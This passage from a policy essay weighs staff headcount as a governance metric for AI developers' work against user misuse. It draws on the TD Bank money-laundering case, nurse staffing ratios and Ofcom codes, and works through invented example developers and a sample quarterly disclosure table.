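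On October 10, 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme. It agreed to pay about $3.09 billion to four US agencies and accepted five years of probation and several years of outside monitoring (Financial Services Perspectives, 2024). The settlement also capped the bank's assets and limited its expansion (White & Case, *Lessons Learned from DOJ’s First Money Laundering Plea*), which may do more harm than the fine to a bank that wants to grow.

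The budget was central to the government's case against TD Bank. Morristown Minute's *TD Bank Faces $1.8 Billion in Penalties for Bank Secrecy Act* reported from court documents that senior executives enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget could not rise from year to year even though profits and risks were growing. The bank postponed or cancelled projects that would have improved its monitoring. According to IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, the bank's monitoring system stayed essentially the same from 2014 to 2022. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, including most cheques and all domestic transfers through the main American clearing system. Criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts.

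If transactions had grown by 10% a year, a flat budget would have paid for less than half as much checking per transaction after eight years. Better software could have made up the difference, but the bank was putting that off too.

The unmonitored 92% also shows how backlog, a common measure of workload, can mislead. Suppose software that covers 8% of the volume produces enough alerts for 100 analysts. At the same rate of alerts, full coverage would need 1,250. Yet if the 100 analysts cleared every alert on time, an inspector who looked only at their backlog would conclude that the team was large enough. The same could happen at an AI developer that runs its classifiers on only part of its traffic, so figures on reviewers' workload mean little without the share of activity that the software checks.

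TD was punished for failing to run an adequate programme, as the law required, rather than for breaking a rule on staff numbers. The authorities used the bank's spending limit to show that the programme failed because of choices by senior executives. We can't tell how much of the $3.09 billion was for understaffing, since the bank also admitted filing inaccurate reports on cash transactions and conspiring to launder money. There is also no comparison bank to show how much of the $670 million a larger budget would have stopped. But the case does show that an adequacy clause can be enforced when investigators can read a company's internal budget decisions and punish it for them. However, the penalties came ten years after the bank's monitoring began to stagnate, when the money had already moved.

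### Which of the conditions AI developers meet

Staffing figures were most useful in these fields when the task was stable, researchers knew how staffing affected results, everyone counted the same thing, and the records did not depend on the employer's word. Few cases met all four conditions:

| | Stable task | Known link to results | Agreed definition | Independent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
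| Queensland's nurse ratios | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for deaths, surveys for staffing |
| Nursing homes' payroll data | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Audit metrics | Mostly | Partly | Yes, but never used | Planned |
| TD Bank | Partly | Not measured | No | Only after an investigation |
| Misuse work at AI developers | No | No | No | No |

A nurse's work changes little from year to year, so a staffing ratio set in 2016 still made sense in 2018. By contrast, the number of bans Anthropic issued rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, and a better classifier can remove most of a review team's work in a day. A fixed number of reviewers per million users could therefore go from far too low to wasteful within six months.

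Some trust and safety work is more stable. American nursing homes must have a licensed nurse on the premises at all times, however many residents they have. An AI developer could likewise keep someone on duty at all times who is qualified to judge a threat and allowed to call the police. Automation would make such a rule obsolete more slowly than a staffing ratio, because the rule ensures that someone can make a decision, regardless of how many decisions there are.

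Nobody has published a study that links the number of misuse staff at an AI developer to the harm that users do. Harm is easier to measure in hospitals, which record a death whether or not a nurse noticed the patient getting worse. An AI developer may have no record of a fraudster its reviewers missed. It could still copy the method of the English hospital study by comparing accounts flagged during thinly staffed shifts with those flagged during normal ones. If the accounts from thinly staffed shifts stayed open longer and their users did more damage before being banned, the developer would have a first estimate of how much harm an extra analyst prevents. The estimate would not cover abuse that the developer's classifiers never flagged.

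The lack of an agreed definition is easier to fix. A regulator could make staff counts comparable by listing which jobs to include and how to count contractors and part-time work. Problems with nursing homes' turnover figures suggest that the first definition would have flaws, and that companies near the boundary would rank quite differently under another reasonable one.

Independent records would be easier still to require. AI developers already have payrolls, contractors' invoices and logs of who opened which case and when, but no outside body routinely collects them. If the records covered every day of the year, a developer could not pass an audit by borrowing engineers from other teams for a week. A regulator could therefore require common definitions and proper records within a year or two, although it could not stop the work from changing. It would need those records before anyone could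 work out how many people are enough.

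## Arguments for and against headcount as a governance metric

Although nobody yet knows how staffing affects misuse at AI developers, there is a serious case for counting the staff. Olson makes part of it by treating headcounts as evidence of "a disturbing imbalance" between safety and the effort to make models more powerful. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some work against misuse needs human judgement.
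2. Developers spend too little on this work because other people bear much of the harm.
3. The worst outcomes are too rare for anyone to measure directly.
4. Outsiders can observe and audit staffing.
5. Developers should therefore have to disclose their staffing or employ a minimum number of people.

These five steps are a reconstruction, as are the objections to them that have no named author.

### Work that needs a person

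OpenAI still pays people to make some safety decisions, though it has strong reasons to automate them. Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name a friend or relative whom ChatGPT can notify if they seem at serious risk of harming themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a trained person reviews every notification before it is sent. Trained reviewers also assess threats to other people, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. A mistaken notification could reveal a private crisis to a relative, and a misjudged threat could send the police to someone who was writing fiction.

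However, OpenAI describes both groups of reviewers as small teams. Its practice supports employing some people, but doesn't show that a developer needs many.

The usual objection to headcount as a metric is that software is replacing these staff. Britain's Ofcom has addressed this for one narrow task, checking images that software has matched to known child abuse material. Under its *Draft illegal content codes of practice for user to user services*, the amount of human review should depend on how accurate the software is. Reviewers should prioritize the matches most likely to be wrong, and the platform should record how many matches they checked and how many were false alarms. A company with better software can then employ fewer reviewers, but it has to measure the software's accuracy first. The objection is therefore a reason not to require a fixed number of reviewers, but it doesn't refute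 the premise that some work needs people.

Software can also stop working when attackers change their methods. A child safety expert told Kelley and colleagues that offenders might switch to a new type of image generator, which would force defenders to rebuild their detection tools. An expert on extremism described landscape pictures with hidden fragments of terrorist propaganda that followers recognised but the platforms' moderation missed. Current models may well catch that trick, but someone has to notice the next one. This supports keeping a few experts more strongly than it supports keeping hundreds of reviewers.

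### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose an investigator costs a developer $200,000 a year and prevents $1 million of fraud. If the developer bears 10% of the losses from fraud, through lawsuits and bad publicity, the investigator saves it only $100,000. The developer would lose money by hiring the investigator, although society would be $800,000 better off. The developer would break even if it bore 20% of the losses.

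The logic is standard economics, but the evidence that AI developers behave this way is weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) describes an industry in which competition and ambition "far outpace safety infrastructure and norms". An expert on harassment complained to Kelley and colleagues that companies spend heavily on AI that is ten years away and too little on current problems. Both are critics' opinions, and a small share of an enormous budget could still be enough.

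Courts could give developers a reason to hire trust and safety staff, even without a staffing rule, by making them pay more of the cost of safety failures. In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province alleges that the company failed to warn the police after flagging the suspect's conversations.

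Lawsuits are less useful against ordinary fraud, because victims seldom learn which model wrote the message that fooled them. Lawsuits could also discourage developers from looking for abuse. Part of British Columbia's complaint is that OpenAI had flagged the conversations, and a developer that flagged nothing would be harder to accuse of ignoring a warning. Any rule on staffing should therefore also require developers to report how much of their traffic they screen.

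### Disasters too rare to count

Suppose one developer has a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe caused by misuse, such as a biological attack, and another has a 0.5% chance because its safety team is better. After ten years, the first has a 90% chance of a clean record and the second has a 95% chance. There is about an 86% chance that both records are clean, in which case a regulator who looked only at catastrophes would see no difference between the developers. To detect the difference in risk by the usual statistical standards, the regulator would need roughly 4,700 years of records from each type of developer.

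This is a good reason to look at precautions as well as results. But most misuse is common. Developers deal with fraud, harassment and threats every day, and outsiders can sometimes see the failures without staffing data. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report that found this kind of failure.

Testers can also simulate rare events. For example, they can open an account, behave like someone planning an attack, and time how long it takes a person at the company to notice. Unlike headcount, these drills show whether a team can recognise the danger and act on it.

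Premise 3 therefore supports staffing figures mainly for the most catastrophic kinds of misuse. But total headcount is least informative there, because the work depends on a handful of specialists. A developer with 300 safety staff could lose both of its pathogen experts and report a fall in headcount of less than 1%.

### What an auditor can see

An auditor can check payrolls and contractors' invoices, so staffing is easier to verify than most of what developers publish about safety. But a developer can raise its headcount by giving existing employees new job titles. An auditor could prevent this by counting hours spent on listed tasks, so that an engineer who spends a quarter of the week on misuse classifiers would count as 0.25 full-time equivalents, whatever their department. The developer would then need time records, which many engineers would hate keeping and some would fill in by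 guessing.

Headcount also doesn't measure what staff know or what they look for. OpenAI's investigators used to search for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not for signs that users were suicidal or in distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company could have doubled the number of investigators and still missed those users. O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI has since brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. If they are outside advisers, the company gained their expertise without changing its headcount. Publishing staff numbers by type of harm would reveal some gaps, but only for harms that someone had thought to list.

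A safety team's authority is even harder to count. Lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to call the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, hiring more reviewers would not have helped, because the global affairs team could still have overruled them.

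Developers with weak teams also have little reason to volunteer their numbers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may resist disclosing evidence of weak safety practices, and that they point to competitors with weaker governance to justify their own. Published staffing figures could help them do this. A developer that had 30 safety staff but needed 100 could defend its staffing by pointing to a competitor that reported three.

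### From a count to a rule

The four premises support disclosing headcount much better than they support setting a minimum. To set a minimum, a regulator also has to know roughly how many people are enough, and that this number will stay the same for a few years.

A fixed ratio of reviewers to users would soon go out of date and would treat very different companies alike. Ofcom faced a similar problem with online platforms and rejected a "one size fits all" approach in its *Volume 4 illegal harms consultation*. Most of the measures it proposed depend on a platform's size and risks.

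A minimum headcount could even make protection worse. Suppose a developer can afford either 100 reviewers, or 50 reviewers and a team of engineers who would cut the number of cases by two-thirds. With the engineers, half as many reviewers would handle a third of the cases, so they could spend 50% more time on each. A minimum of 100 reviewers would rule this out. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Headcount now results from a developer's decisions about the work, but under a minimum, developers would make some of those decisions to reach the required headcount.

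### Four invented developers

The objections are easier to weigh with examples. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood are imaginary developers whose staff numbers give a poor idea of how well they deal with misuse:

| Developer | Misuse staff last year | Misuse staff now | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 | 200 | Moved 100 engineers into the safety department |
| Birch | 120 | 60 | Introduced a better classifier |
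| Cedar | 800 | 800 | Launched an image tool against its safety staff's advice |
| Dogwood | 15 | 15 | Published the weights of its new model |

Anyone who ranked these developers by the change in headcount would praise Alder and worry about Birch, and would be wrong both times.

A hypothetical developer, Alder, could double its trust and safety headcount from 100 to 200 by reclassifying 100 engineers from other departments who work on spam filters and logins. The headcount would suggest that Alder had doubled its commitment to safety, even though nobody's work had changed. A table of hires, transfers and departures would reveal this, because it would list all 100 engineers as transfers. Alder may still be right to count them. If they were already stopping fraudsters from opening accounts, the old figure was too low and the new one is more accurate. Alder should then recalculate last year's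 figure on the same basis and report no growth.

Birch has gone from 120 reviewers to 60 since it introduced a new classifier, which a headcount metric would record as a large loss of capacity. But weekly cases fell from 60,000 to 20,000, so the time available for each case rose from 4.8 minutes to 7.2. Birch could have produced the same numbers by making its old classifier less sensitive, and only a test of how much abuse the software misses can show whether detection improved or more abuse is going unflagged. Headcount also doesn't capture the new risk at Birch. If attackers find a way to flood the classifier and cases return to 60,000 a week, reviewers will have only 2.4 minutes for each.

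Judged by headcount, Cedar would look the safest because it has by far the largest team. Its reviewers remove abusive images quickly and answer appeals within a day, but their workload grows every month because Cedar's managers released an image tool that the safety staff had asked them to delay. Headcount would not reflect that disagreement, and hiring 200 more reviewers to handle the extra work would make Cedar look even safer.

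Dogwood's 15 employees test models before publication. Users run the models on their own computers or through other companies, so Dogwood has no conversations to review and cannot tell how many users it has. A minimum number of reviewers per user would be impossible to calculate, and a flat minimum would make Dogwood hire people with nothing to do. Its headcount would show that it has a small testing team, but not how well the models' refusals survive retraining or whether the companies that host the models employ anyone to watch for misuse. If Dogwood also ran its own chatbot, a staffing rule could sensibly apply to that service alone.

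### A minimum, a disclosure or a warning sign

A regulator can use headcount in three ways, and some require much better evidence than others.

A legal minimum headcount requires the strongest evidence, because a company that falls short is breaking the law even if its users are safe. The regulator should be able to show that developers below the minimum do more harm, that hiring would reduce that harm, and that the minimum will not soon be obsolete. No such evidence exists for a minimum number of reviewers per user. A minimum for round-the-clock cover, like the one American nursing homes already have, is easier to defend. Filling one post at all hours takes five or six people after allowing for holidays, illness and training. Separate posts for violence, self-harm and weapons would take about 16 people, which any company that runs a chatbot for hundreds of millions of users can afford.

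A regulator can justify requiring companies to disclose headcount without knowing how many staff they should have. It needs to show only that the figures would be reasonably comparable, useful to someone and safe to publish. Disclosure is also one of the few ways to learn the right number, because researchers could compare staffing with results across companies and over time.

Publishing some staffing details could help criminals. For example, a scammer who learned that a developer had no Vietnamese-speaking reviewer at weekends might target Vietnamese speakers then. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that most concerns about disclosing safety measures are manageable, partly because some information is much less risky than the rest. A developer could publish the number of languages it covers and give the list of languages and the staff rota only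 to the regulator.

Using headcount as a warning sign requires less evidence than any other use of it. Suppose a regulator asks for an explanation whenever a developer's anti-misuse staff shrinks by 20% in a quarter. If seven of ten such drops in a year have harmless explanations, such as a better classifier or a move to contractors, the regulator still finds three real problems early, and the other seven companies lose only a few days writing a reply. The same record would be a bad basis for fines, because seven of the ten companies would be fined for harmless changes.

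A team that shrinks by 5% every quarter loses a third of its people in two years without ever setting off the trigger, so the regulator should also compare each figure with those from one and two years earlier. It should track each type of job separately, since Twitter lost safety engineers much faster than safety staff in general. A team of constant size can also be overwhelmed if its cases triple, so the regulator should ask the same question when cases per reviewer jump.

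### Measures that could replace or supplement headcount

Several other measures are closer to what the public wants from these teams. Developers could make each of them look better than it should:

| Measure | What it adds to headcount | How a developer could flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a person sees a severe alert | Whether staff are available when it matters | Classify fewer alerts as severe |
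| Backlog | Whether staff can keep up | Close cases without reading them properly |
| Missed and mistaken enforcement | Whether decisions are right | Choose easy cases for the test |
| Languages covered | Who is left out | Count anyone who studied the language at school |
| Vacancies and turnover | Whether the team is losing experience | Delete unfilled posts |
| Spare capacity for a crisis | Whether the team could cope with a surge | List reserves who have never practised |
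| Power to delay a release | Whether anyone listens to the staff | Count trivial advice that managers accepted |

The time until a person sees a severe alert is probably the best single measure. It gets longer when a team has too few people or has them on duty at the wrong hours, and it stays meaningful when software improves. OpenAI already aims to review notifications to trusted contacts in under an hour, but its announcement gives no results.

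An average would be a bad way to report how long alerts wait for review. If reviewers see 95 alerts after 20 minutes and five after ten hours, the average wait is 49 minutes. The company would meet a one-hour target on average even though five people in danger waited ten hours. A useful report would also give the wait that the slowest 5% of alerts exceeded, and would measure waits from when the user sends the message. Measuring from when the software flags the message would leave out any delay in the software.

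A growing backlog is one of the clearest signs of understaffing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. Publishing the number and age of waiting cases would show how serious the problem is and whether it is getting better. But a short queue is reassuring only if the software is flagging the right conversations.

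Missed abuse is harder to measure because nobody has flagged it. If one unflagged conversation in 100,000 is harmful, staff would have to read about 100,000 private conversations to find one harmful example, which is slow and intrusive. Planted test cases avoid this. Independent testers can write them, vary the language and the type of harm, and keep them secret from the reviewers. But the cases will cover only the kinds of abuse the testers can imagine, so the results would overstate how well reviewers catch new methods.

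Mistaken enforcement is easier to measure than missed violations, because a second reviewer can re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. The two error rates should be considered together, since a developer can reduce either one by letting the other rise. Ofcom's draft codes similarly ask platforms to set and balance targets for speed and accuracy. Planted test cases would also expose a developer that shortened its queues by making its classifier less sensitive.

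Raw enforcement counts are much less useful. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) criticised OpenAI for giving no baseline for its police referrals. Two hundred referrals could indicate vigilance if reviewers had considered 250 accounts, or great reluctance if they had considered 20,000.

Spare capacity matters most in a crisis. In June 2026 Ofcom decided that many large or high-risk platforms should prepare for emergencies in which a surge of illegal or harmful material threatens public safety. According to Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026), the platforms' usual moderation may not be enough then. Each platform should be able to assemble a temporary team from several departments and afterwards analyse how well its plan worked. Parliament still had to consider the measures.

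An AI developer could train people in other departments to help at short notice when, for example, a new jailbreak spreads overnight. It would then not have to pay reviewers to sit idle all year. A count of full-time misuse staff would leave out these reserves, but an unannounced drill would show how many of them were working on the problem two hours after the first call.

Written rules are only a starting point for judging whether safety staff have the power to delay a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 75% for explaining its governance structure to the public, but a developer could score well for openness about a safety panel whose advice it always ignored. Developers would reveal more by publishing how often safety staff recommended a delay and how often managers agreed. A count of zero recommended delays would be ambiguous, because staff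 might have had no concerns or might have given up raising them.

### A one-page disclosure

OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin. Such a report could show staffing alongside these other measures on a single page. The example below uses invented numbers for an imaginary developer, Elm, which runs a popular chatbot.

| Elm: work against misuse | Previous quarter | This quarter |
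|---|---|---|
| Employees (full-time equivalents) | 150 | 180 |
| In policy / engineering / review / investigation | 14 / 34 / 72 / 30 | 14 / 58 / 76 / 32 |
| Hired / transferred from other teams | 12 / 0 | 21 / 24 |
| Left | 9 | 15 |
| Vacancies | 10 | 22 |
| Contract reviewers (full-time equivalents) | 310 | 240 |
| Share of traffic screened by classifiers | 97% | 97% |
| Cases sent to reviewers | 640,000 | 410,000 |
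| Share of reviewers' time spent on cases | 84% | 91% |
| Severe alerts | 4,900 | 5,200 |
| Median wait until a person saw a severe alert | 16 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Wait exceeded by the slowest 5% | 1 hour 10 minutes | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Waiting cases at end of quarter / age of oldest | 21,000 / 6 days | 9,000 / 11 days |
| Planted test cases missed | 30 of 400 | 46 of 400 |
| Accounts banned | 520,000 | 700,000 |
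| Sampled bans found to be wrong | 30 of 1,000 | 31 of 1,000 |
| Languages with a reviewer on duty at all hours | 9 | 6 |
| Trained reserves available within two hours | 40 | 25 |
| Launches that safety staff advised delaying / that managers delayed | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| Lines checked by an outside auditor | None | Staffing, waits and backlog |

Elm's press office would naturally announce that the safety team had grown by 20%. The breakdown by job lists 24 of the 30 additional employees as engineers, and the same number of people transferred from other teams. Elm may have given the transferred employees new work or only changed their titles. Apart from transfers, the team grew by six people.

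Fifteen employees left Elm, compared with nine in the previous quarter, and its vacancies more than doubled. Elm may be trying to expand or struggling to replace people. If most of the leavers were investigators, the loss of experience would be more serious than a regulator would infer from the total, so the regulator should ask which jobs they did.

Elm also cut 70 contract reviewers. The total number of employees and contractors working against misuse fell from 460 to 420, about 9%, in the same quarter that the press office could report 20% growth.

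Elm's cases fell by 36% even though it kept screening 97% of its traffic. If each reviewer works 450 hours a quarter, the time spent on cases fell by only about 10%, and the average case took 19 minutes, up from 13.5. This suggests that software has taken over many of the easy cases. The remaining reviewers are busier, so Elm cut more reviewers than the drop in workload justified.

The median severe alert reached a person slightly sooner, but the wait for the slowest 5% more than tripled. Those alerts, about 260 in total, each waited over three hours and 40 minutes. Reporting only the median would have made this look like an improvement. The backlog also shrank, but its oldest case is older than before. Reviewers may be putting off the hardest cases, or may lack someone qualified to decide them.

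Elm missed 11.5% of the planted test cases, up from 7.5%. The new classifier may therefore be reducing cases partly by overlooking abuse. The evidence is inconclusive, because a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in 20 if nothing had changed. Elm should run a larger test before cutting more reviewers.

The error rate for bans barely changed, but Elm banned many more accounts, so the estimated number of wrongly banned accounts rose from 15,600 to 21,700. The people who handle appeals should therefore expect more work.

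In the same quarter, the contractors left, three languages lost their round-the-clock cover, and the slowest alerts became much slower. The likely explanation is that Elm ended a contract that supplied night reviewers. Elm could check this in an afternoon by sorting the delayed alerts by language and hour. It also has 15 fewer reserves, which would make a sudden surge harder to handle, and its regular reviewers have less time to spare.

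Managers followed the safety staff's advice on one launch out of three, after following it both times in the previous quarter. These are too few launches to establish a trend. A regulator should ask what the staff feared about the two products that went ahead against their advice, and whether it happened.

The outside auditor checked the figures for staffing, wait times and backlog for the first time this quarter, so some of the apparent changes may come from better counting. Nobody outside Elm has checked the figures for planted tests, sampled bans or advice on launches. The auditor should check these next, because they are the figures Elm could most easily improve by choosing what to include.
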